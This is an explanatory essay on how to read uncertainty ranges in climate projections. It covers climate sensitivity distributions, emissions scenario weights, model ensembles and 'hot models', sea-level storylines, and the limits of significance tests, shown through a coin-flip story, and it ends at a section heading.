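The averages add directly, and the standard deviations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Water vapour makes the largest contribution to the warming, but clouds account for almost nine-tenths of the variance in the total. With a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.13, the formula gives a 90% range of 2.0 to 7.2 °C. The lower edge is close to that of the IPCC's 2021 range, but the upper edge is more than 2 °C higher.

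Cloud feedbacks remain the main difficulty. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Report* (2021), the full assessment behind the *Summary for Policymakers*, attributes about 70% of the differences in climate sensitivity between models to them. It also finds that models with a sensitivity above 5 °C or below 2 °C are less consistent with past climate change, though it does not rule out any model on its sensitivity alone. Evidence from past climate change can lower the upper edge of a range when feedback estimates alone would leave it high.

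The upper end also depends on assumptions that the data do not settle. A bell curve for f gives some probability to values of 1 or more, at which warming would never level off, so anyone who uses the formula has to choose where to cut the curve off. The upper end depends on the choice of prior as well. Roe and Baker point out in the supplement to their paper that their formula matches a prior in which all values of f are equally probable. Some other studies had treated all values of the climate sensitivity as equally probable, which gives more weight to high warming. In the illustration with f = 0.6 ± 0.1, and with warming above 10 °C ruled out, switching to that prior raises the probability of more than 5 °C from about 5% to about 18%.

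Feedbacks may also change as the planet warms. Roe and Baker estimated that two known effects, the faster loss of heat from a warmer planet and a weakening water-vapour feedback, would lower f by only 0.01 to 0.02. The changes would have to be about 25 times as strong to remove the lopsidedness completely.

### The dispute over narrowing the range

Roe and Baker went further and concluded from their formula that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range for climate sensitivity. In *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) accept the formula but call this conclusion a mathematical artefact.

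Hannart and colleagues object to how Roe and Baker measured uncertainty. Roe and Baker used the standard deviation for the feedbacks (f), but for the warming they used the probability of a value between 4.5 and 8 °C. Hannart and colleagues repeated the calculation with a mean f of 0.65 and also found that this probability stayed between 18% and 20% as the standard deviation of f rose from 0.10 to 0.20. But the probability of a fixed band away from the centre is a poor measure of spread. If f were known exactly, the warming would be 3.4 °C and the probability of the band would be zero. The probability rises as f becomes slightly uncertain, then falls when the uncertainty is so large that the distribution spreads far past the band on both sides. Roe and Baker's values lay in between, where the probability hardly changes.

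The uncertainty in the warming shrinks roughly in proportion to the uncertainty in f when measured by an ordinary measure of spread, such as the width of the middle half of the distribution. In the illustration above, halving the standard deviation of f from 0.10 to 0.05 narrows the 90% range from 2.1–5.1 °C to 2.5–3.8 °C, which is less than half as wide.

The formula explains why the range is lopsided and why small errors in the feedbacks become large errors in the warming, but Hannart and colleagues are right that it gives no reason to think research cannot narrow the range. Roe and Baker expected the next IPCC report to give much the same range as the 2007 report, and in 2013 it did, with a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C instead of 2 to 4.5 °C. By 2021 the likely range had narrowed to 2.5 to 4 °C.

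### What two edges leave open

The edges of a range and the probability between them do not determine a distribution, because many differently shaped curves can have the same probability between the same two values.

Räisänen (2005), in *Probability Distributions of CO2-induced Global Warming as Inferred Directly from Multimodel Ensemble Simulations*, fitted two curves to the climate sensitivities of 15 models. A bell curve gave a 90% range of 2.0 to 5.0 °C. A lognormal curve, which is lopsided towards high values and never goes below zero, gave 2.1 to 5.3 °C. Both fitted the models acceptably. Räisänen also drew artificial samples of 15 from the lognormal curve. Only 26% of them were lopsided enough to distinguish from bell-curve samples, so 15 models are too few to reliably tell the two shapes apart.

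Choosing a bell curve or a lognormal curve hardly changes the edges of the range, which would move more with a different set of 15 models. The choice matters much more further out, where the fitted curves give a probability of a sensitivity above 6 °C of about 0.3% for the bell curve and about 1.9% for the lognormal, more than six times as high.

Räisänen applied the same method to the warming reached when carbon dioxide doubles after 70 years of steady increase, and obtained a 90% range of only 1.0 to 2.4 °C with a bell curve. Because the oceans warm slowly, uncertainty about the eventual warming, including its long upper tail, carries over only partly into projections for this century.

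An IPCC statement can leave the shape of the distribution even more open than two fitted curves do. In 2007 the IPCC said that climate sensitivity was likely to be between 2 and 4.5 °C, with a most likely value of about 3 °C, and very likely to be above 1.5 °C. It could not exclude values substantially higher than 4.5 °C, and it published no distribution to go with these statements. Rogelj, Meinshausen and Knutti (2012) needed one to compare emissions scenarios, so in *Global warming under old and new scenarios using IPCC climate sensitivity range estimates* they used a computer to generate 10,000 distributions that all fitted the statements.

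For each distribution, the program drew eight numbers at random, such as the probability below 2 °C and the highest possible value. These numbers set six points on a cumulative probability curve, and a smooth line joined the points. Rogelj and colleagues kept only distributions with a single peak, no sudden bends and at least 66% of the probability between 2 and 4.5 °C.

| | Lowest of the 10,000 | Average distribution | Highest of the 10,000 |
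|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above 1.5 °C | 90% | 95% | over 99% |
| Probability between 2 and 4.5 °C | 66% | 76% | 96% |
| Probability above 4.5 °C | under 1% | 14% | 33% |
| Most likely value | 2.6 °C | 3.0 °C | 3.6 °C |

Under the same published wording, the probability that the sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C could thus be either less than 1% or one in three. The average of 14% is a reasonable summary, but it depends on how the program drew its numbers, and Rogelj and colleagues describe some of their assumptions as partly subjective. Individual studies they list differed almost as much, giving probabilities from 5% to 34% that the sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C.

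These differences affect the answers to policy questions. Rogelj and colleagues repeated some calculations with four extreme distributions from their collection. If greenhouse gases and other influences together stabilised at the equivalent of 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the average distribution gave a 60% probability that eventual warming would exceed 2 °C, while the extreme ones gave 57% to 89%. The 90% ranges for warming in 2100 under four newer scenarios could be up to 41% wider or narrower than with the average distribution.

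The 2021 report gives both a likely and a very likely range for the same quantity. Having four edges instead of two narrows down how the probability could be spread, but a reader still can't tell whether most of the probability above 5 °C lies just above that value or much higher.

### When an unlikely edge matters

The shape of the upper tail may seem a detail when so little probability lies there, but a decision depends on the size of the consequences as well. Suppose that damage grows with the square of warming, so that 6 °C does four times as much damage as 3 °C. In the illustration with f = 0.6 ± 0.1, the probability of warming above 5 °C is about 5.5%. Let 6 °C stand for all of that band. The average of the squared warming below 5 °C is about 9.8, so the expected damage, which is the damage in each band multiplied by its probability, has two parts:

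below 5 °C: 0.945 × 9.8 ≈ 9.3

above 5 °C: 0.055 × 6² ≈ 2.0

The band above 5 °C has 5.5% of the probability but contributes 2.0 of the 11.3 expected damage, or roughly 18%. The lowest 5% of the distribution contributes less than 2%. Using only the central estimate of 3 °C would give a damage of 3² = 9, which underestimates the expected damage by about a fifth.

The calculation needs an upper limit on warming, here 6 °C, because the expected damage would otherwise be infinite. Hannart and colleagues show that the formula's upper tail falls off so slowly that the warming has no finite mean or variance. A limit of 10 °C gives a share of 18%, the same as the simple calculation, and a limit of 20 °C gives about 20%. The share depends more on how fast damage is assumed to grow with warming. The band would contribute about 10% of the total if damage grew in proportion to warming, and about 27%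 if it grew with the cube of warming.

Suppose that the total expected damage is 100 billion dollars, and that a government can spend 10 billion on a measure that would prevent all damage if warming exceeds 5 °C but have no effect otherwise. The money has a 94.5% chance of being wasted. On average, though, the measure prevents about 18 billion dollars of damage, so a government that weighs costs by their probability should buy it. If the government had instead multiplied the total by 5.5%, as though damage were the same at every level of warming, it would have valued the measure at 5.5 billion and rejected it.

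The answer also depends on the probability of warming above 5 °C, which the edges of the range do not determine. A very likely range of 2 to 5 °C is consistent with a probability as high as 10%, if there is almost no chance of warming below 2 °C, but also with a probability of 1%. If the damage at each level of warming is the same in both cases, the measure would prevent about 32 billion dollars of damage on average at 10%, and about 3 billion at 1%. At a price of 10 billion dollars, it is worth buying if the probability is 10% but not if it is 1%.

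## Ranges that are not probability distributions

In 2001 the IPCC projected that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100. It attached no probability to this range, so the methods for comparing the likelihood of outcomes near the edge and the centre of a range do not apply.

The edges of the range were the lowest and highest results from a set of calculations. The IPCC ran a simple climate model with 35 emissions scenarios, none of which included policies to limit climate change. It also adjusted the model to imitate seven complex climate models in turn. The highest result combined high emissions with a sensitive climate, and the lowest combined low emissions with an insensitive one.

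Knutti, Allen and colleagues (2008), in *A Review of Uncertainties in Global Temperature Projections over the Twenty-First Century*, give two reasons why the range is hard to interpret. It did not show how probable warming above 5.8 °C was, and it combined uncertainty about emissions with uncertainty about the climate's response without showing how much each contributed. John Reilly and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had raised the first of these points in *Science* in 2001, objecting that readers could not tell whether the extremes had a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 1,000 chance. A government weighing the cost of protection against expected damage would value the protection a hundred times more in the first case than in the second.

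### Assigning probabilities to the inputs

In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001), Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper, whose simple model the IPCC had used, tried to supply the missing probabilities. They gave each of the 35 scenarios the same weight. For climate sensitivity they used a lopsided curve with 90% of its probability between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and they chose similar curves for the carbon cycle, aerosol cooling and the mixing of heat into the ocean.

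They then cut each curve into slices of equal probability, 25 for climate sensitivity and five for each of the other three, and ran the model once for every combination:

35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 109,375 runs

Because every combination was equally probable, the share of runs below a given warming was the probability of that warming or less.

| Probability of less warming | 1% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% | 99% |
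|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming, 1990–2100 (°C) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 5.6 |

The 90% range was 1.7 to 4.9 °C. Warming had a 1.7% chance of falling below the IPCC's range of 1.4 to 5.8 °C and a 0.6% chance of exceeding it, so the IPCC's range contained almost 98% of the probability.

The extremes are improbable because they require several unlikely things to happen together. If 5.8 °C required the highest of the 35 scenarios and a climate sensitivity in the top 5%, its probability would be 1/35 × 1/20, or 1 in 700. Moderate warming is much more probable because many combinations produce it, such as high emissions with low sensitivity or the reverse. The number of heads in 100 coin flips clusters around 50 for the same reason.

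These probabilities depend on Wigley and Raper's assumptions. They replaced their sensitivity curve with a flat one, which barely changed the result. They did not test the equal weights they gave the scenarios, although they wrote that this assumption needed further investigation. They also chose to treat the IPCC's sensitivity range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C as a 90% range, although the IPCC had never attached a probability to it. Using the IPCC's current 90% range of 2 to 5 °C would make the highest warming more probable and the lowest less probable. They left out possible faults in the model's structure and climate "surprises", and acknowledged that both could widen the range.

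### Do emissions have probabilities?

The experts who built the scenarios had refused to give them any weights, even equal ones, which looked neutral. Their report said that no scenario was the most likely. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, criticised this refusal in *Nature* in 2001. He argued that policymakers cannot judge a risk without some idea of its probability, and that readers will make up their own probabilities if experts do not provide them. He concluded that experts who know how the scenarios were built should give their best estimates, labelled as subjective.

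Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, two of the scenarios' main developers, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments, which cannot be run for the twenty-first century. Population, technology and policy also depend on one another, so values drawn at random for each may not make sense together. They feared that subjective probabilities would hide real uncertainty behind invented expert opinion.

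Knutti and colleagues recommend a separate range for each emissions scenario because people can choose how much to emit but not how strong cloud feedbacks are. The IPCC has presented its main temperature projections this way since 2007. Human choice is a better reason to separate emissions from the climate's response than the argument about repetition. That argument would also rule out a probability for climate sensitivity, since there is only one Earth. The percentages in climate projections already express degrees of belief, so they don't require repetition.

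Emissions scenarios without probabilities are enough for some users but not for others. Governments negotiating a treaty need to know what would happen under each option, and a forecast of their own decision would not help them. A port authority building a sea wall has almost no influence on global emissions, so for it they are an outside uncertainty, just as clouds are. It has to weight the scenarios somehow, even if only by designing for one and ignoring the rest.

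The weights make a large difference. The table uses the IPCC's 2021 ranges for 2081–2100 and approximates each side of a range as half of a bell curve.

| Scenario | Warming (very likely range) | Approximate chance of more than 3 °C |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | 1.4 °C (1.0 to 1.8) | under 0.1% |
| SSP1-2.6 | 1.8 °C (1.3 to 2.4) | under 0.1% |
| SSP2-4.5 | 2.7 °C (2.1 to 3.5) | 27% |
| SSP3-7.0 | 3.6 °C (2.8 to 4.6) | 89% |
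| SSP5-8.5 | 4.4 °C (3.3 to 5.7) | 98% |

With equal weights on all five scenarios, the overall chance of more than 3 °C of warming is about 43%. If someone considers SSP5-8.5 impossible and weights the other four equally, it is about 29%. The two calculations use the same physics and differ only in the weights. A single range across all five scenarios, 1.0 to 5.7 °C, would hide the choice of weights, and adding a sixth scenario at the top would widen the range without any new evidence about the climate.

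### The 2026 scenarios

Climate modellers have since removed the highest path. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven new emissions scenarios, which climate modelling groups will run for the next IPCC assessment. Van Vuuren and colleagues consider the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. The new lowest path no longer keeps warming below 1.5 °C, because global emissions have not fallen as the older low scenarios assumed.

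Central estimates of warming by 2100 in the highest scenario have dropped from 4.6 to 3.3 °C, according to bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026), which is based on reporting by Carbon Brief. US President Donald Trump had already declared in May that the United Nations' climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, quotes his post, which named RCP8.5, the predecessor of SSP5-8.5. But the warming calculated from RCP8.5 was conditional on its assumptions about emissions and other influences on the climate, so the calculation remains untested if the world emits less.

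The IPCC assesses published scenarios but does not write them. Its chair, Jim Skea, told delegates at a meeting in Bonn in June 2026 that there are "no IPCC Scenarios". He also warned that the range of temperatures might not narrow in the same way as the range of emissions, because of uncertainties in the physical climate.

A rough calculation shows why. In all five of the 2021 projections, the upper edge is about 30% above the central estimate. This fits a finding by Knutti and colleagues that the uncertainty is roughly the same percentage of the warming in every scenario. Applied to the new highest scenario, it gives an upper edge of

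3.3 × 1.3 ≈ 4.3 °C

On the same half-bell-curve approximation, warming would have about a one in eight chance of exceeding 4 °C. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from a consortium of modelling groups, also warns that warming in the new high scenario could exceed 4 °C by 2100. The range for a path like SSP2-4.5 is still 2.1 to 3.5 °C, because the new scenarios do not improve knowledge of clouds or oceans.

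The new set of seven paths still has no probabilities. The paths are meant to cover a wide range of plausible futures, and the number of paths near a given level of emissions does not indicate how likely that level is. But calling SSP5-8.5 "implausible" is a vague judgement about likelihood. It moves some way towards Schneider's position, because modellers who can rule out a path as too unlikely have begun to rank the paths by likelihood.

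### Why models are not a random sample

Choosing a single emissions scenario removes one obstacle to reading a range as a probability, but the range often comes from a collection of climate models that are not a random sample. Each research institute contributes the model it has. Knutti and colleagues call the result an "ensemble of opportunity", which nobody designed to cover the full uncertainty.

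The models' errors are also related, because institutes copy successful methods, read the same papers and share computer code. Britain's UKESM1, for example, is built on HadGEM3, another British model in the same collection, and both have a climate sensitivity above 5 °C. Treating them as independent evidence for a high sensitivity would count their shared assumptions twice.

Suppose that each model's error has a correlation of ρ with every other model's error. The average of n such models is then only as accurate as the average of

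n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 33 models and a correlation of 0.2, this is 33/7.4, or about 4.5. However many more models join, the figure cannot exceed 1/0.2, or 5. In 2011 Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated from errors in simulations of the recent climate that a collection of 24 models was equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent ones.

Errors that all the models share also make their spread too narrow as a guide to uncertainty, because these errors don't make the models differ from one another. If half the variance in the models' errors is shared, the spread is √0.5, or about 71%, of the typical error.

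The range can also change depending on which models ran each scenario. In the collection that Knutti and colleagues reviewed, the spread appeared smaller for a high-emissions scenario than for a low one because some models had run only one of the two. Among the models that had run both, the spread was larger for the high-emissions scenario, as expected.

The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) showed bell curves fitted to model results but cautioned readers, for the same reasons, not to treat them as probability distributions. The report set the likely range of warming for each scenario at 40% below to 60% above the model average, an expert judgement based on several methods. The range extends further above the average partly because a warmer world may absorb less of the carbon dioxide people emit, an effect most of the complex models left out.

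### Two readings of an ensemble

Statisticians have two main ways to relate a collection of models to the real climate. One treats each model as the truth plus an error, with errors that average to zero across the models. The uncertainty is then the standard error of the models' average. Knutti and colleagues describe a method by Reinhard Furrer and colleagues that works this way. The other approach treats the real climate as exchangeable with the models, meaning that it behaves like one more draw from the same distribution, so the uncertainty is the spread of the models.

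For the 33 models behind the 2021 projection, these are the narrow range of 2.7 to 3.1 °C and the wide one of 2.1 to 4.0 °C. The two readings also disagree about how often reality should fall outside the whole collection. If the models are independent and each is equally likely to be too warm or too cool, the chance that all 33 err on the same side is

2 × (1/2)³³ ≈ 1 in 4 billion

If reality is exchangeable with the models, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 34 places in a ranking from coolest to warmest, so the chance that it is coolest or warmest is 2/34, or about 6%.

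In 2010, James Annan and Julia Hargreaves tested both readings by ranking the observed temperature, rainfall and air pressure at many places among the values from the models used in the 2007 report. The observations should nearly always rank near the middle if the truth-plus-error reading is right, and should take every rank about equally often if the exchangeable reading is right. The results fitted the exchangeable reading much better, although the observations ranked near the middle slightly too often, which suggests that the models' spread was a little too wide.

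This is good evidence against the narrow range and some evidence for the wide one. But Annan and Hargreaves tested the models on today's climate, which modellers can check their work against during development. They can't do that for the climate of 2100, where an error shared by all the models may matter much more.

### Lowering the probability or moving the edges

In 2013 the IPCC took the range covering the middle 90% of model results but gave it a probability lower than 90%. For an intermediate scenario, this range was 1.1 to 2.6 °C of warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100. The IPCC called it only "likely", to allow for uncertainties the models did not cover and for differing levels of confidence in the models.

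The relabelling changes how a reader should treat the edges of the range. If "likely" meant exactly 66%, the edges would lie 0.954 standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve instead of 1.645. The standard deviation would then be about 1.7 times (1.645/0.954) what the model spread implies, and a true 90% range would run from about 0.6 to 3.1 °C. Because "likely" means at least 66%, this is the widest 90% range the label allows on a bell curve.

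By 2021 this approach no longer worked, because the newest models were not centred on the IPCC's best estimate. *2024 global temperature record is consistent with model-predicted warming* (Mann, Steinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that average climate sensitivity rose from about 3.3 °C in the previous generation of models to about 3.8 °C in the new one, with individual models as high as 5.6 °C. Researchers called the models that warmed the most "hot models".

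The IPCC left the hot models in the collection but corrected its temperature ranges to account for them. This time it kept the 90% label and lowered the upper edge, from 4.0 °C to 3.5 °C for SSP2-4.5. For effects such as regional rainfall, it often grouped results by the amount of global warming instead of by date. A hot model reaches 2 °C too early, but it may still give a reasonable picture of a world that is 2 °C warmer.

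### The case for screening hot models

Many researchers who study crops, floods or heatwaves use climate models' results directly, without the IPCC's corrections. In 2022 Zeke Hausfather, Kate Marvel and three other climate scientists warned in *Nature* that a plain average of the new models overstates warming. They suggested either organising results by level of warming, as the IPCC had done, or keeping only models whose transient climate response was between 1.4 and 2.2 °C, the IPCC's likely range. The transient climate response is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year, which takes about 70 years. It is smaller than the climate sensitivity because the oceans are still warming at that point.

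Past warming justifies the screening. Models that warmed more in recent decades also tend to have a higher transient response, so researchers can fit a line through the models and read off the response that matches the observed warming, a method called an emergent constraint. In *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) applied it to 31 models and observations up to 2024. They estimated a transient response of 1.81 °C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C. The record warmth of 2023 and 2024 raised the estimate only slightly, and models with a response close to 3 °C still did not fit the observations.

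Removing every model outside the likely range may improve the central estimate, but it tends to make the resulting range too narrow, because up to a third of the probability lies outside the likely range. It also leaves no models for studying the most damaging outcomes.

Mann and colleagues object that the choice of which models to remove can be criticized as subjective and could introduce a bias. They compared the average of the models with three temperature records for 1880–2022 and calculated how much they had to scale the modelled warming to match the observations. The scaling factor averaged 0.98 for the full collection, which had warmed about 2% too much, and 1.06 for the screened one, which had warmed about 6% too little. They prefer to keep all the models and apply the factor.

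A model that reproduces twentieth-century temperatures can still project too much future warming. High sensitivity to greenhouse gases and strong cooling from aerosols can offset each other in the past, but the model may warm too much once aerosols decline.

### Were the hot models right?

In August 2026, the news article *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) claimed that the discarded models had been the accurate ones and reported that existing policies would lead to 3.25 °C of warming instead of 2.6 °C. The claim is based on a study led by Gergana Gyuleva at ETH Zurich, but the study reached a more limited conclusion.

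Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming*, used two emergent constraints. The first was the familiar one based on past temperatures, but they removed an estimate of internal variability. Natural fluctuations had reduced the warming between 1981 and 2014, the period an influential earlier study used. By their analysis, estimates from trends ending in 2014 were about 0.3 °C too low, partly because of these fluctuations and partly because they missed the warming since.

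The second constraint came from satellites that have measured the Earth's energy imbalance since 2001. The imbalance is the sunlight the planet absorbs minus the heat it gives off. Most models have similar trends in the imbalance but differ in their trends for absorbed sunlight and emitted heat. In models with a high transient response, the planet absorbs much more sunlight as clouds and ice retreat, and gives off much more heat as it warms. Gyuleva and colleagues compared both trends with the satellite data.

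| Evidence | Best estimate of the transient response |
|---|---|
| Temperatures 1981–2024, unadjusted | 1.7 °C |
| Temperatures 1981–2024, variability removed | 1.8 °C |
| Temperatures 2001–2024, variability removed | 2.0 °C |
| Energy imbalance 2001–2024 | 2.4 °C |

They proposed a range of 1.9 to 2.6 °C, compared with the IPCC's 1.2 to 2.4 °C. The lower edge comes from the energy imbalance and the upper edge from the 2001–2024 temperatures. The midpoint, 2.25 °C, is 25% above the IPCC's best estimate of 1.8 °C, which explains the headline. The midpoint is also just above the 2.2 °C limit that Hausfather and his co-authors suggested for screening models, so applying that limit would exclude models exactly at the new midpoint.

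The range that Gyuleva and colleagues call "very likely" is the overlap of two 90% ranges, so it does not necessarily have a 90% probability of containing the true value. The overlap contains the true value only if both ranges do. If the two ranges are independent, the probability that both do is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

Another way to combine the evidence is to treat both estimates as bell curves and multiply them. This gives about 2.2 °C (1.9 to 2.6 °C) with the 2001–2024 temperatures, almost the same as the published range, and about 2.1 °C (1.7 to 2.5 °C) with the longer temperature record. Both calculations assume that errors in the two kinds of evidence are independent, which is doubtful because both kinds rely on the same models. The choice of period has little effect on the estimate, but the energy imbalance raises it. Using temperatures up to 2024, Gyuleva and colleagues and Boardman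 and colleagues both get 1.8 °C.

The result therefore depends on whether the satellite trends are a good test of a model. Across the models, these trends correlate at 0.73 with the transient response, compared with 0.87 for the temperature trends since 1981. No model matched both the satellite trends and the temperature trend since 1981, and only one family of models matched both over the shorter period. Gyuleva and colleagues could not rule out natural variability as the reason recent temperatures point to a higher value, and in a conference abstract they describe estimates from shorter, recent trends as "much more uncertain". Aris quotes Drew Shindell of Duke University, who welcomed the removal of variability but was not yet convinced that the radiation trends are a good test. Steven Sherwood of the University of New South Wales called the conclusion plausible.

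Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of Earth's energy imbalance*, looked at the average size of the imbalance instead of its two components. In 13 of 30 models, the average for 2001–2025 was statistically consistent with satellite measurements. Models with a climate sensitivity of 3 to 5 °C did best. This result also favours the upper half of the IPCC's very likely range, but does not support models above 5 °C.

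The evidence from 2026 weakens the case for removing every model with a transient response above 2.2 °C, but it does not support the hottest models, whose responses of up to 3 °C are outside even the new range. The figure of 3.25 °C is also doubtful, because it multiplies all of the 2.6 °C by 1.25, including about 1.4 °C of warming that has already happened. Increasing only the remaining 1.2 °C by a quarter gives a total of about 2.9 °C.

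### Sea level and the processes left out

A range can also mislead by omitting something that scientists know about but cannot yet calculate. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s across its scenarios. The figures excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because no model could simulate it reliably. The IPCC stated that it was giving neither a best estimate nor an upper bound, but readers could easily mistake 0.59 metres for a maximum.

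The 2013 report included estimates of faster ice flow and gave a likely range of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 for the highest-emissions scenario. Many readers took 0.98 metres for the worst case. John Church and his colleagues, who wrote the sea-level chapter, corrected this in a letter to *Science*. They had assessed the range only as "likely", so there could be a substantial chance of the rise exceeding 0.98 metres. They had not assessed a worst case because the evidence was too weak.

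In 2021 the IPCC gave likely ranges for sea level rise by 2100, compared with 1995–2014, of 0.32 to 0.62 metres under SSP1-2.6, 0.44 to 0.76 metres under SSP2-4.5 and 0.63 to 1.01 metres under SSP5-8.5. These ranges include only processes that scientists understand well enough for medium confidence. Separately, the IPCC said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, and it used a storyline to describe how this might happen.

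A storyline is a physically plausible chain of events to which nobody has assigned a probability. In one storyline, the floating ice shelves that hold back Antarctica's glaciers break up earlier than expected. Some of those glaciers rest on ground that lies below sea level and slopes downwards inland, so as they retreat, the ice at their edges becomes thicker and flows faster. Very tall ice cliffs exposed by the break-up may collapse under their own weight. Greenland also loses ice faster than the standard models project.

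With these processes included, the central two-thirds of the IPCC's low-confidence projection for SSP5-8.5 runs from 0.63 to 1.60 metres. The lower edge is the same as before, but the upper edge is 0.59 metres higher. A reader who had only the likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres, with its central estimate of 0.77 metres, might try to extend it with a bell curve. The upper side would have a standard deviation of

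(1.01 − 0.77) / 0.954 ≈ 0.25 metres

so 1.60 metres would be 3.3 standard deviations above the centre, with a chance of about 1 in 2,000 of a higher rise. The low-confidence projection puts about 17% above the same level. Neither figure is an assessed probability. The first assumes that the omitted processes will not occur, and the second depends on models and expert estimates in which the IPCC has little confidence.

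Planners can still use a high-end figure that has no probability attached if they can postpone part of the decision. In its 2012 plan for protecting London and the Thames estuary, England's Environment Agency assumed that sea level would rise about 0.9 metres by 2100, but it also checked which defences would cope with a rise of up to 2.7 metres. The agency monitors sea level and other indicators so that it can bring forward the larger works if the sea rises faster than assumed.

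## Within the range but not typical

People often count a forecast as successful if the outcome falls inside a range with a stated probability. The economist Robert Murphy criticised this habit in 2019 with a story about a carnival showman and a coin, published on the website of the Institute for Energy Research, an American organisation that argues against carbon taxes. *The Case Against a Carbon Tax* (McGillis, 2019) gives the institute's reasons, including that the tax rates are arbitrary and that a tax in the United States alone would achieve little. That paper accepts the IPCC's physical science for the sake of argument. Murphy usually does too, but in the coin article and two sequels he argues that climate models are less reliable than the public believes.

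### The showman's coin

In the story, a showman invites you to flip his coin 100 times. If at least 40 flips are heads, he pays you $100. Otherwise, you pay him $100. A fair coin gives at least 40 heads 98% of the time, so the bet looks excellent, but you suspect the coin is biased. The showman then lets you test it with 25 flips. He charts the expected number of heads after each flip, with a band that contains 95% of the results a fair coin would give. He explains that as long as the count stays in the band, the test gives no reason to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

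Heads come up nine times, on flips 4, 6, 13, 14, 16, 17, 19, 20 and 21. A fair coin would average 12.5. The count stays below half the number of flips throughout, and it drops out of the band at the 12th flip, with only two heads, before returning. The showman says the coin has performed "well within the 95% spread" and that there is every reason to trust it.

Murphy points out that a result inside the band means only that a fair coin would give so few heads at least 2.5% of the time, not that anyone can be 95% confident the coin is fair. He leaves readers to decide whether to take the bet, then shows them a chart of climate model projections. Observed surface temperatures since 2005 are mostly below the models' average, and some are close to the lower edge of the 95% band.

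Murphy said in the discussion under his 2019 blog post, *Should We Trust the Climate Models?*, that he had made up the flips to resemble the climate chart.

### Why passing the test is weak support

Murphy is right that failing to reject a hypothesis does not confirm it. Statistical tests use a P-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis and all the other assumptions are correct. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a large P-value shows only that the data are not unusual under the hypothesis. The same data may be just as unsurprising under many other hypotheses.

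For 25 flips of a fair coin, the 95% band runs from 8 to 17 heads. Nine heads is within that band, but it is also within the 95% band of any coin whose chance of heads is between about 18% and 57%.

A loaded coin can easily pass the showman's test. One of Murphy's readers looked up the chance of getting seven or fewer heads, which is just below the band. That chance is 2.2% for a fair coin, 15% for a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, and 51% for one that lands heads 30% of the time. The 40% coin would therefore pass about 85% of the time, and even with 100 flips it would pass more often than not.

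Another reader objected that the showman had chosen which hypothesis got the benefit of the doubt. In a drug trial, the company has to produce evidence against the assumption that its drug does not work. If the showman had assumed that his coin lands heads 40% of the time, he could not have rejected that after nine heads either, since such a coin averages ten.

Researchers often mistakenly take a nonsignificant result to mean that there was no effect. *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* cites surveys of five journals in psychology, neuropsychology and conservation biology, in which 38% to 63% of the sampled articles made this mistake. One published study reported that lamb kills were "not correlated" with the hours trappers worked, although the correlation in its data was 0.50.

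### "Consistent with" and "typical"

An outcome is consistent with a hypothesis if it is not so improbable under the hypothesis that the chosen test rejects the hypothesis. It is typical if it is close to what the hypothesis makes most probable. An outcome is either consistent or not, depending on where the tester sets the threshold, but it can be more or less typical. In *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, Rovetta (2026) describes results with P-values near 1 as typical and those with lower P-values as increasingly atypical. Even a very small P-value does not mean that a result is impossible under the hypothesis.

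For 25 flips of a fair coin, the two ideas compare as follows.

| Heads | Chance of a result at least this far from the average | Probability compared with 12 heads | Inside the 95% band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| 10 | 42% | 63% | Yes |
| 9 | 23% | 39% | Yes |
| 8 | 11% | 21% | Yes |
| 7 | 4% | 9% | No |

Twelve heads and eight heads in 25 tosses are equally "consistent with" a fair coin, but eight is only about a fifth as probable. Nine is somewhat atypical, though a fair coin gives a result at least that far from the average almost a quarter of the time.

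Rafi and Greenland (2019), in *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science*, imagine a gambler who wants to bet on tails and first tests the coin for a bias towards heads. If the first few flips are all heads, the gambler has to decide how many in a row would be enough to abandon the bet. A fair coin has an 11.5% chance of giving nine or fewer heads in 25 flips, so that result is about as surprising as three heads in a row (12.5%).

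Whether that is enough to cause suspicion depends on the stakes and the observer's outlook as well as the statistics, according to *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025).

### Comparing the fair coin with a rival

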